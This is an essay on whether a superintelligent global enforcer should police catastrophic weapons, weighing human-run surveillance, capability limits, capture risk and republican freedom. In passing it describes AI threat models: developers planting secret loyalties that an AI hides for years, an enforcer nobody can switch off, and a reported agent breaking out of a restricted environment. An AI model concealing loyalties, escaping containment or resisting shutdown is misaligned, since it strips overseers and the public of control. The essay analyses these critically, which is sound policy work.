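Several recent proposals would restrict superintelligence itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would first build it, then use it for a worldwide halt that might last decades. The report rates this path as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium-risk for a harmful lock-in. It rates a race by the American government to dominate AI as high-risk on all of these except misuse. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour a halt, and they also call the plan difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy".

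Company leaders have proposed slower progress instead of a halt. In September 2026, Amodei set out three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as some banks do with regulators.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

By November, Amodei was calling for legislation. One of the five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

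On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. That position would be hard to reconcile with an enforcer that acts on its own judgement.

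#### What would policing these limits take?

To do the policing with weaker AI, humans would first need a reliable way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) replies for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore comply with a limit on perplexity and still produce much more capable models.

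Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this loophole using models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the most capable downloadable models. If the result applied to the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. A level of ability two years away would then arrive in just under four years. The delay could be valuable, but the cap would not limit capability permanently.

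Inspectors would also need access to secrets. The evaluation group METR had deep access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and reveal that it had relied on redacted material, which may be enough for readers who trust METR. Rival governments would probably want to see the evidence themselves, but it would be the information each side most wanted to keep from the other.

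Somebody would then have to act against violators. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as saying that companies should press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

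Some of this might improve quickly. According to Constantin, OpenAI reports that it suspended work on its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of a restricted environment. So a company can stop when it sees a reason to. The US government has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. MacAskill thinks leaders in both countries would want to slow an extremely rapid intelligence explosion because it would threaten their own positions. He adds that each country would probably find out if the other started speeding up, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

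Agreements of this type are a problem for advocates of an enforcer, because the enforcer would itself exceed the limit. If governments can police the limit, they can already do one of the enforcer's most important jobs, preventing rival superintelligences. If they can't, superintelligence will probably come from an unpoliced race, and the winner may not have designed it to protect everyone.

### Too slow, too divided, too corruptible

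The table compares the human-run arrangements with the enforcer.

| Arrangement | Coverage | Speed | Reliability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National surveillance under treaty | Everyone, unless a state drops out | Minutes, with human review | Limited by the weakest states | Good while states keep their own courts and police |
| Controls on laboratories and chips | Known dangers that need something rare | Slow, but usually fast enough | High until the rare item becomes common | Good |
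| Network of AI police | Wherever there are sensors | Seconds to raise an alarm | High only if mistakes are independent | Fair, since people can replace one monitor at a time |
| Provably beneficial surveillance | Everyone, in principle | Not yet specified | Unknown | Depends on outside oversight |
| Superintelligent enforcer | Wherever there are sensors | Seconds to decide, minutes to arrive | Possibly the highest, but one fault could affect everywhere | Poor, unless the machine cooperates |

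A defender of the enforcer can reply that the human-run arrangements look good only because the table assumes competent institutions, while real ones are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that in the years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses". In Bostrom's imagined case of the biology blogger, governments would have only days or hours to respond.

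Humans are also divided. The agreements of 2026 are voluntary or unfinished, although the companies' leaders say the danger is serious. Human police can also take bribes or use their cameras against political opponents, so a system that works well now may be useless or oppressive in ten years.

The objection that humans act too slowly applies more to legislation than to daily policing. A legislature needs years to create a police force, but once the force exists, an officer can act within minutes. Governments could prepare for dangers they can foresee, such as an engineered pathogen, and give officials emergency powers in advance. Unforeseen weapons are harder to police, because somebody must first understand the new threat and then change what every monitor is looking for. Division between countries is a more serious problem than speed when one uncooperative country is enough to let a pathogen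 out. The risk of corruption in a human government favours a superintelligent enforcer only if the enforcer and its makers would be less corruptible.

### Where only a superintelligence would do

The enforcer is necessary only for dangers that it could stop and human-run policing could not. A pathogen that takes a team a year to make isn't one of these, provided that every state takes part in the policing, because human investigators would have months to find the team. A bomb that someone can assemble in two minutes isn't one either, because the enforcer would also arrive too late unless a robot was already in the room.

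An intermediate case is a weapon that people can make in hours or days from common materials, by a method that weaker AI wouldn't recognize. A superintelligence might discover the method first. It could then describe the warning signs to the police, who could watch for them with ordinary software.

Telling human officers what to look for fails if the description also reveals how to build the weapon. In the "easy nukes" world, an officer who knew which arrangement of glass and metal to look for would know how to build the bomb. With thousands of officers, somebody would almost certainly leak it. The superintelligence could keep the pattern secret and tell officers only whom to stop, but they would then be carrying out orders they couldn't check. In practice the machine would have the authority, even if people still made the arrests. The need for secrecy is a better reason than speed for giving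 the superintelligence authority, and it applies to any weapon simple enough to describe in a few sentences.

A superintelligence might also be needed to deal with states that refuse inspection. A human authority without overwhelming force couldn't disarm a great power that was preparing a "safe first strike", but a superintelligence might find a way to disable the weapons or persuade the government to give them up. However, it would need access to the weapons or the government before the attack, and a state that keeps out human inspectors would try to keep out the machine too.

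Human police with weaker AI would also be badly outmatched by a hostile superintelligence that was already running. Only something of similar ability could be expected to contain it, though that might be several superintelligences that check one another instead of a single global enforcer. An agreement that stopped everyone from building a superintelligence would prevent this danger.

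## Could the enforcer be captured or abused?

Even if only a superintelligence could keep people from using some weapon, building the enforcer would be a mistake if it created greater dangers than it removed, which premise 6 denies. Some of those dangers would come from the machine's own goals, if its makers failed to align it. Others would remain even if it obeyed perfectly, because somebody would still have to choose its orders.

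### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom warns that a surveillance system kept on standby would allow "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a government builds the system for rare emergencies and a later ruler only has to switch it on. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the police could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would still be there when less scrupulous people took office. Sanchez thought that panic or misguided confidence could lead to abuse, just as malice could.

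Would-be dictators normally have to build a secret police force while their opponents can still organize against them. A ready-made system removes that delay.

The risk also accumulates over time. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that control passes to somebody who would abuse it, the chance of this happening within a century is 9.5 per cent. Over the 200 years that Goertzel allowed his AI Nanny, it is 18 per cent. Keeping the risk to 1 per cent per century would require a yearly chance of about one in 10,000. These figures are illustrative, but no government has a record long enough to show that it could meet that standard.

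Bostrom himself acknowledges that stronger social control could protect despots from rebellion. He adds that constant surveillance could let a dominant ideology or an intolerant majority impose itself on every part of life, because people with unpopular beliefs could no longer hide in anonymity. A world government, he writes, could reduce useful competition between states, become rigid or drift away from the public interest. It would also be a "single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology or interest group captured it, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

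In an endnote, Bostrom considers rulers who are willing to kill much of their own population. Today such killing usually harms the ruler too, because it provokes revolts and wrecks the economy. A centralized AI police force could suppress the revolts, and robots could replace the workers. Several such regimes could together kill enough people to reach his threshold for civilizational devastation. He adds that the same technology would weaken the motive for killing, since the ruler would already be secure and could afford to give everyone a high standard of living. But people would then depend on the ruler's goodwill, because they could no longer win concessions by striking or rebelling.

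### Builders who favour themselves

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and the coup collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. If an illegal order needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about 0.004 per cent. Real soldiers influence one another, so this calculation overstates the protection. But a force of copies of one AI gives no such protection unless its makers train it to refuse illegal orders.

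Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them.
- Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, which those systems might pass on to the successors they help to build.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for planning, hacking and weapons design.

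An enforcer would make each of these easier. Plotters usually have to acquire overwhelming force secretly, whereas the enforcer's builders would acquire it openly, as part of the official plan. A secret loyalty to its makers might also be very hard to detect, because the machine could stop real attacks for years and reveal the loyalty only when its makers' interests conflicted with everyone else's.

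The builders could abuse the enforcer without plotting a coup. They might exempt their own officials from surveillance for security reasons, or define "dangerous AI project" to include the work of every laboratory except theirs.

### When control changes hands

Even honest builders can't choose everyone who will control the enforcer after them. Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) reports that global freedom declined in 2025 for the 20th year in a row. The trend could reverse, but democratic governments that are given permanent power today could later become autocratic.

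A new ruler could appoint new officers to run the High-tech Panopticon, but couldn't do the same with a superintelligent enforcer. Whether the enforcer would be safer depends on whether people can still change its instructions. If they can, anyone who takes over that process controls the enforcer. Fixed instructions would prevent a later takeover, but would also prevent anyone from correcting the builders' mistakes. Goertzel wanted his AI Nanny to be open to suggestions from "thoughtful humans" that it is misreading its goals. Somebody would have to decide which humans count as thoughtful, and anyone trying to seize the enforcer would have reason to seek that role.

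### More and more becomes forbidden

Abuse could also develop without a coup, as officials find new uses for an existing power. Bostrom would limit the enforcer to preventing acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns. That limit is weak, because large majorities have also strongly condemned heresy and homosexuality. To protect minorities, the enforcer's mandate would have to name mass destruction specifically.

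Police licence-plate cameras have outgrown their original purpose. The American company Flock promised cameras that read plates, but according to *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Bondank, 2026), it built surveillance that can track dissenters. In November, Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026) reported that officers in three police departments had misused Flock databases for unauthorized searches or personal tracking. It also reported that American immigration officers scan cars at random, against their own department's privacy rules.

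American courts disagree about when police need a warrant to search license-plate records. In October, a federal judge threw out evidence from a warrantless search of Flock's license-plate data, which a deputy had run because a car had a California plate. Flock expects a higher court to overturn the ruling, according to Constantin (2026) in *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*. But a California court dismissed a challenge to San Jose's warrantless searches of its own plate records, as Nishar and Crocker (2026) report in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*.

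Governments have used surveillance against political opponents. Eleven African countries have spent a combined $2 billion or more on "smart city" systems with cameras, plate recognition and AI analysis, according to HRF's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter*. CMS's *AI Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa*, which discusses the same research, notes that the footage has led to few prosecutions and that Mozambique placed cameras where the political opposition is concentrated. In India, which has no dedicated law on facial recognition, the Delhi police's surveillance of a protest in 2026 led to a High Court case, according to Kava and Karunakaran's *Explained*. In part of China, AI systems combine biometric and other data into individual profiles that cover religious practice and what officials call "ideological reliability", according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*.

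AI reduces the resources such uses require. *World Development Report 2026* explains that it can turn surveillance from a targeted, resource-intensive activity into a persistent one, and that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import the technology. New laws can also make surveillance easier. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) found that repressive leaders have already tried to use social media age checks for invasive surveillance.

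Many of these accounts come from campaigners, and none gives the share of searches that were improper, so they don't show how common abuse is. They do show that abuse occurs in democracies as well as dictatorships, and that institutions outside the police can help check it. The Kentucky judge let a lawsuit go ahead against a detective who had arrested an innocent man solely because of an AI facial recognition match. The city council of Menomonie, Wisconsin, voted to cut Flock's cameras from its budget. No outside court or council could overrule a worldwide enforcer unless its builders deliberately gave one the means to do so.

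### An ideology that nobody can remove

A captured enforcer would be most dangerous if its rule could never end. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked what could make totalitarian rule stable. He thought such regimes had tended to weaken when a leader died and less committed successors took over. The example of richer and freer countries also undermined belief in the system. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no such countries, and technology might solve the problem of succession.

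*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI could help a regime stay in power. Regimes struggle to keep their supporters loyal, but an AI's values can be stored and copied, so a regime could preserve its ideology in the systems that run it. Accurate lie detection could help it find disloyal officials. Leaders might also use AI to make binding commitments that their successors couldn't undo. For illustration, a regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year has less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting 200 years. If AI reduced the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, the regime would have an 82 per cent chance of lasting that long.

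*Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* reports that internet freedom improved strongly where people had removed repressive leaders, such as in Bangladesh. If a superintelligent enforcer protected a repressive regime, people might never be able to remove it, and this lock-in would prevent similar improvements.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term, because the technology crosses borders easily and a state can't frighten an AI agent into confessing or obeying. Automation could also leave the state with many unemployed and disaffected citizens. These are good reasons to doubt that an ordinary dictator could use AI to rule forever, but they apply less to a global enforcer, which would have no foreign rivals and would probably prevent anyone from building a rebellious AI. If the enforcer itself refused to obey a dictator, people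 would be free of that dictator but still subject to the enforcer's own goals.

### Who declares the emergency?

Some of Bostrom's critics think even discussing such powers is risky, because governments have often used emergencies to expand their authority. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call this the "Stomp Reflex". They note that Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, and that governments used emergency powers more in 2020 than ever before. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's size and severity. This doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths, since governments may use more of them when a disaster is worse in ways the data don't capture.

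Cremer and Kemp's example of nuclear weapons is closer to the case of an enforcer. The threat of sudden war led the United States to give the president alone the ability to launch a nuclear attack. It also led to much greater secrecy, which did little to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They add that the organizations most likely to create catastrophic technologies, such as powerful states and large technology companies, often control the surveillance too. An enforcer run by those organizations would be unlikely to stop them.

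*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) makes a related criticism using securitization theory, which holds that leaders can win acceptance for measures people would normally reject by presenting something as a threat to survival. The paper distinguishes threats, which are direct and looming, from risks, which may be distant and uncertain. A government can stop responding to a threat when the threat ends, but one that tries to remove every condition that might make a catastrophe possible always has more to control. In the "easy nukes" world, for instance, it might first target people who assemble bombs, then physics students, and finally anyone who criticizes the ban on physics.

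Hobson and Corry also ask who would speak for "humanity". They fear that a "global security elite" could present its own interests as everyone's. An enforcer's builders would face this problem when they specified whose survival and which way of life it should protect.

Cremer and Kemp call mass surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", and Hobson and Corry describe him as advocating urgent exceptional measures. Bostrom's defenders reply that these critics mistake a conditional argument for a recommendation. The defenders are right about what he claims, since he presents only reasons for surveillance that other considerations could outweigh.

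However, whatever Bostrom intended, the critics' main worry is that a ruler who wants these powers only has to assert that the condition is true, and outsiders may be unable to check. A government could announce a black ball, refuse to describe it because the details would help attackers, and demand obedience. A dishonest government could do the same when no black ball exists.

Cremer and Kemp would put proposals for reducing such risks before deliberative assemblies and then the wider public. This could expose weak arguments and make it harder for a small group to decide what counts as a threat. It would be difficult to do worldwide, because most members of a representative world assembly would come from countries where debating the enforcer openly might be dangerous. Only 9.1 per cent of internet users live in countries that Freedom House considers free online, according to Hendrix and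 Jahangir's *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (2026).

### Several keys and partial views

Bostrom's main safeguard against abuse is "structured transparency". The system would operate only with the permission of several independent parties, and each decision-maker would see only the information needed for the decision. For example, one official might review a suspicious list of laboratory purchases without knowing the buyer's name, and a judge would reveal the name only if the list justified an investigation. Bostrom thinks cryptography and machine learning might make such a system both effective and somewhat resistant to misuse.

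Requiring more keyholders to approve an action makes abuse harder but can also block a response to a real attack. Suppose each keyholder has an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and an independent 5 per cent chance of failing to approve a response in a real emergency.

| Keys needed to act | Chance that corrupt keyholders could misuse the system | Chance that a real emergency goes unanswered |
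|---|---|---|
| The only key | 10 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Any one of five | 41 per cent | 0.00003 per cent |
| Any three of five | 0.9 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| All five | 0.001 per cent | 23 per cent |

Requiring approval from three of the five keyholders would leave about one emergency in 860 unanswered. That is a sensible compromise by ordinary standards, but the enforcer may need to miss no more than one attack in a million. Keyholders could avoid this problem by approving the system's operation for a week at a time instead of approving each response, but then they couldn't block an abusive arrest before it happened.

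Keyholders may not be independent either. Bostrom mentions in another endnote that the plotters of the 1991 coup against Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. If officials of one government hold all the keys, every key can change hands in a day. Spreading the keys across rival countries would make them much harder to collect, so structured transparency is probably most useful against a later seizure of control.

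An officer who sees only evidence of weapons can't use the system to follow a former partner. Requiring the keyholders' consent for every new category of forbidden conduct could slow the gradual expansion of what is forbidden. But keyholders might all want the same expansion, for instance to catch tax evaders, or they might trade favours by letting one another target domestic critics.

Structured transparency gives little protection against dishonest builders, who write the software and may choose the keyholders. Independent experts would have to inspect the enforcer before anyone switched it on, and they might still miss a secret loyalty. Giving officials only partial views limits what they can see, but the enforcer would still see everything.

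To prevent lock-in, the keyholders would have to keep disagreeing about politics and religion, and they would need a way to stop the enforcer. If it shut down whenever one keyholder refused to renew it, no one could use it to impose a single ideology without every keyholder's consent. However, any keyholder could then threaten to leave the world unprotected unless the others met its demands.

Having people hold the keys is a poor safeguard for a superintelligent enforcer, because the enforcer acts on its own judgement. If it has to wait for human permission, it is closer to the human-run policing it was supposed to replace. If it can act without permission, the keys matter only while people can still switch it off.

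Bostrom acknowledges that even a well-intentioned surveillance project might be subverted during development, or have design flaws that appear only after it has run normally for a while. A project that worked perfectly might still inspire others to build systems without the same democratic safeguards. That last danger seems realistic, since The Innovator reports that Chinese companies have already marketed surveillance systems to more than 80 countries.

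### Would it be safer to build it in calm times?

Bostrom suggests that a careful surveillance project might reduce the risk of totalitarianism even if it is itself risky. If people start it during a relatively calm period, it might pre-empt a less well-intentioned project that a government would otherwise rush through in a crisis. How quickly Congress passed the Patriot Act makes this argument plausible.

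For the early project to reduce the risk overall, it must satisfy

*a* < *c* × *p* × (1 − *r*),

where *a* is the chance that the early project leads to totalitarianism without a crisis, *c* is the chance of a crisis that would otherwise set off a panicked project, *p* is the chance that the panicked project would lead to totalitarianism, and *r* is the chance that a crisis would sweep away the early project's safeguards and make it equally dangerous. This simple version treats the risks as small enough to add together. If *c* is 20 per cent and *p* is 50 per cent, the early project's own risk must be below 10 per cent even if its safeguards are certain to survive. If there is an even chance that a crisis would remove them, the limit falls to 5 per cent.

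The early project has a disadvantage because the world takes on its risk even if no crisis comes. Calm times also don't guarantee good intentions. CMS describes research which found that governments were installing mass surveillance even in countries that, according to the researchers, faced no terrorist threat or serious crime problem.

The two projects might also differ in how easily people could undo them. In a crisis, a government would probably build something crude with the officers and software it already had. The result could be brutal, but officials can defect, and a later government can repeal the law behind it. A careful project to build a superintelligent enforcer might be less likely to go wrong but impossible to reverse if it did.

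Bostrom adds that a somewhat higher risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for general protection against Type-1 threats. But a government that wants to avoid panicked decisions can also use calm times to pay for clean air and early warning of disease, or to write emergency laws that expire. Those preparations would make a panicked project less likely without creating an enforcer that someone could capture.

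## Would people under a benevolent enforcer be free?

Suppose a superintelligent enforcer works perfectly for two centuries. It stops every attempt at mass destruction, never harms an innocent person, never serves a dictator and ignores everything else people do. Most people hardly notice it. Whether they have lost any freedom depends on what freedom is.

### Freedom from interference and freedom from a master

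Negative liberty, or freedom as non-interference, is the view that people are free to the extent that nobody stops them from doing what they choose. By this measure, the perfect enforcer takes away very little freedom, because it blocks only would-be mass murderers and keeps everyone else alive to make their own choices.

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a rival "republican" view of freedom as non-domination. He holds that one party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interferer to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. Pettit compares a dominated person who is left alone to a horse that goes where it likes, but only while its rider permits it.

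The two views therefore differ on whether people are free under a ruler who could interfere at will but rarely does. They also differ on law. On the first view, every law takes away some freedom, even if the loss is worthwhile. On Pettit's view, a law dominates nobody if the people under it can effectively challenge it. The 17th-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes rejected such distinctions between laws. The republic of Lucca had LIBERTAS written on its turrets, but Hobbes thought its citizens had no more liberty than the sultan's subjects in Constantinople, since both had to obey.

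### Sparrow's argument

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if computers took control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that this would be a disaster even if the machines were kind. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the reasoning in premises, which amount to this:

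1. Freedom is something people ought to want.
2. Wanting freedom means not wanting a master of any kind.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. Even a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.

It follows that we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Sparrow argues that a friendly machine that interfered only for our own good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. Sparrow sees some merit in the suggestion that the machine could ask people what they want and carry out their decisions, but insists that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". This means that people must be able to check a government that fails to convince them, and to overthrow it if all else fails. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that a superintelligent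 machine could defeat any attempt to overthrow it.

A third reply is that the machine's makers could design it so that it could never be motivated to act against us. Sparrow accepts that this would preserve freedom, but doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. If the machine's motives could never change, any mistake in its model of our interests would also be permanent.

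If any small group could switch the enforcer off, plotters would do so before attacking, but if nobody could, it would dominate everyone. An enforcer that a large majority could stop, but a few plotters could not, might satisfy Pettit. It would also have to be unable to outwit or persuade the majority, which would be hard to ensure with a superintelligence.

Sparrow also uses what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. No one could be a superintelligence's equal, so Sparrow expects people to try to please it, as dogs try to please their owners. That seems doubtful if the machine has ignored everything but mass murder for 200 years, because flattering it would achieve nothing. But the republican objection doesn't depend on how people behave, since they would still survive only because the machine allowed it.

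Sparrow is writing about superintelligence in general, so he doesn't compare life under a superintelligence with life in a vulnerable world. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials, so any stranger could destroy your city on a whim. That is also domination by Pettit's definition. Pettit calls private power over others *dominium* and the state's power *imperium*. A republican in the "easy nukes" world would have to choose between domination by millions of private individuals and domination by one public enforcer.

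Sparrow concedes that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become AI's pet, provided we see the prospect as a threat rather than a promise. His argument therefore makes domination a serious objection to the enforcer, but it doesn't show that the objection is always decisive.

### Would God dominate us too?

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by applying it to God. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being could also interfere in human choices, and nobody could overthrow it. If Sparrow's argument is right, we should hope that no such being exists. Luck thinks that people who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe that God does, must reject one of its premises.

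Luck rejects the first premise. He asks readers to imagine that humans use a friendly superintelligence to create technologies that slowly corrupt them. To protect their luxuries, they decide to attack any alien civilization that might become a rival. A machine able to act against human interests would stop them, but one that could never do so would let the attack happen. Luck thinks the future in which the machine stops them is plainly better, although that machine dominates humanity. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while leaving room for someone to stop us when that is right.

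The comparison with God won't persuade readers who are content to hope that God doesn't exist. The story of the aliens is more persuasive. It fits a narrow enforcer, which intervenes only to prevent mass killing, but gives much less support to a machine that corrects people's ordinary mistakes. Luck himself says that interference has to do enough good to justify the loss of freedom. He would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly.

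Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children because a child can't get adequate care without it. He admits that adults aren't vulnerable in the same way. Parents' power also ends when their children grow up, whereas the enforcer would keep its power over people for their whole lives. Luck's conclusion depends on the dominator being "the right kind of agent", and he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be one.

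### Hobbes and the new social contract

Hobbes gives the enforcer's supporters an older argument. He reasoned that people are equal in that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with accomplices. Without a common power to keep them in awe, they live in a "war of all against all", so each person has reason to agree with the others to obey a sovereign. *Lev AI athan*, a blog essay that compares this sovereign with AI, calls the sovereign "an engineered solution to disorder" whose legitimacy depended more on whether it worked than on its virtue.

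Hobbes argued that people need a sovereign partly because even the weakest person can kill the strongest. With a Type-1 vulnerability, the weakest person could kill a whole city. If the fear of being killed with a knife or musket could justify a sovereign, this much greater fear could justify a more powerful one.

Hobbes also held that subjects must obey only for as long as the sovereign can protect them. Torres's case for a "supersingleton" is similar, since it begins with the worry that cheap weapons are destroying states' ability to enforce the law. Torres would found the new order on a "post-singularity social contract". Under the obvious terms, people would accept monitoring and give up the means of mass destruction, and in return the machine would protect them and otherwise leave them alone.

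However, a superintelligence with its own robots wouldn't need people's taxes, work or soldiers. It could punish people for breaking the agreement, but they would have no way to punish it for doing the same.

The argument from cheap weapons does not support the nearly unlimited authority that Hobbes wanted a sovereign to have. Huemer says that the argument favours "a pretty intrusive state" but that it gives no interesting reason to ban private property or criticism of the government.

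Supporters can also point out that people already live under policing they can't individually refuse. A burglar can't opt out of the law against burglary, and hardly anyone has signed an agreement to obey the police. Most of us don't think this makes us slaves. The republican answer is that citizens can change the law together. Many can also move to another country. People could do neither under a worldwide enforcer that nobody could remove.

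### Who could agree to it?

Some philosophers have argued that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. In the 18th century, David Hume replied that this is like saying a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. The reply is even stronger against a global enforcer, because nobody could move outside its territory.

Explicit consent would need something like a world referendum. Unanimity is impossible, and even 99 per cent approval would leave about 83 million people under an authority they had rejected. The wording of the question would also matter. Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that researchers on existential risk often speak for humanity while defining the danger by values that most people don't share. Under those values, catastrophe means losing both the people alive now and a vast technological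 future. Voters who cared mainly about their own families might accept a temporary quarantine system but refuse a permanent guardian of humanity's potential.

Almost everyone old enough to vote on the enforcer at the start would be dead within a century, so during the second half of Goertzel's proposed 200-year term it would govern people who had never had a say in it.

Consent that can't be withdrawn is sometimes reasonable. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until the ship had passed the Sirens, and a patient under anaesthetic can't call off an operation. But both arrangements are short, and someone else can end them. John Stuart Mill thought that a person who sells himself into slavery gives up the liberty that normally justifies respecting his choices. The same objection applies to a generation that creates an enforcer that no one can remove, and that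 generation also binds its descendants.

MacAskill's proposal in Forethought's essay to make new global institutions explicitly temporary partly answers this objection. He presents it as a way to keep options open, but renewal would also let each generation give its own consent, provided it had a real choice to refuse. If the weapon still exists and there is no defence against it, voters would be choosing between the enforcer and probable ruin, as Hobbes's subjects did. Hobbes thought agreements made from fear were binding. Many people would say that such agreements are prudent but don't make the ruler legitimate.

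### Acts that almost everyone opposes

Bostrom would limit the policing to acts that people overwhelmingly oppose, such as those that more than 99 per cent strongly oppose. Nearly everyone opposes mass murder, but far fewer people might agree to wear a camera to help prevent it. To stop attacks in advance, the enforcer must also interfere with earlier steps that are innocent in themselves, such as buying laboratory equipment or connecting a battery to a piece of metal.

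The threshold also gives no protection to very small groups. A faith with fewer than 83 million followers makes up less than 1 per cent of the world's population, so if everyone else strongly opposed one of its practices, the opposition would exceed 99 per cent. Bostrom's fuller wording also requires disapproval from a very large supermajority of "power-weighted domestic stakeholders". That might protect a practice that powerful people favour, but it wouldn't help an unpopular sect.

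Suppose instead that the enforcer's mandate is only to prevent mass destruction. Pettit's definition implies that the enforcer would still dominate people if it merely chose to keep to this mandate, because it could choose differently tomorrow. If it were incapable of doing anything else, it might not dominate them. The physical design of the system therefore matters more than its instructions. For example, a radiation detector at a port can detect plutonium but can't identify religious dissenters, and a system that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences collects no information about customers' personal relationships.

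In the "easy nukes" world, detectors this narrow wouldn't work. The enforcer would have to recognize a dangerous arrangement of ordinary objects in any home, and cameras that can do that can also see who comes to dinner and what people there read. The enforcer's restraint would then depend on its goals or on people who could stop it. An enforcer is easiest to limit when the weapon requires something rare, but that is also when people least need a superintelligence.

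### What being watched does to people

Even people with nothing to hide may behave differently under observation. Bostrom worries that if everything goes on the record, people will become "more guarded and blandly conventional". There is some evidence for this. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell abruptly in June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Reading the articles remained legal, so some readers probably stayed away to avoid suspicion.

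Observation can also discourage people from trying new methods. *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), by the management researcher Ethan Bernstein, reports his field experiment in a Chinese mobile phone factory. Curtains around some of the production lines hid the workers from their managers, and output on those lines rose by 10 to 15 per cent. Workers had been concealing better methods of their own because explaining them to a manager was more trouble than following the rules, and the curtains let them try things out.

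Both groups had reason to worry about who was watching, whereas people under a benevolent enforcer would not. A closer comparison is a small Finnish study by Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues, *Long-term effects of ubiquitous surveillance in the home* (2012). Ten households volunteered to live with cameras and microphones for six months, watched only by researchers. Most participants got used to it, but they also changed their habits to keep some things out of view. Volunteers who can leave probably mind surveillance less than people who can't, so compulsory monitoring could have a larger effect. But two centuries without a single abuse might also make people forget about the cameras altogether, a possibility nobody has been able to study.

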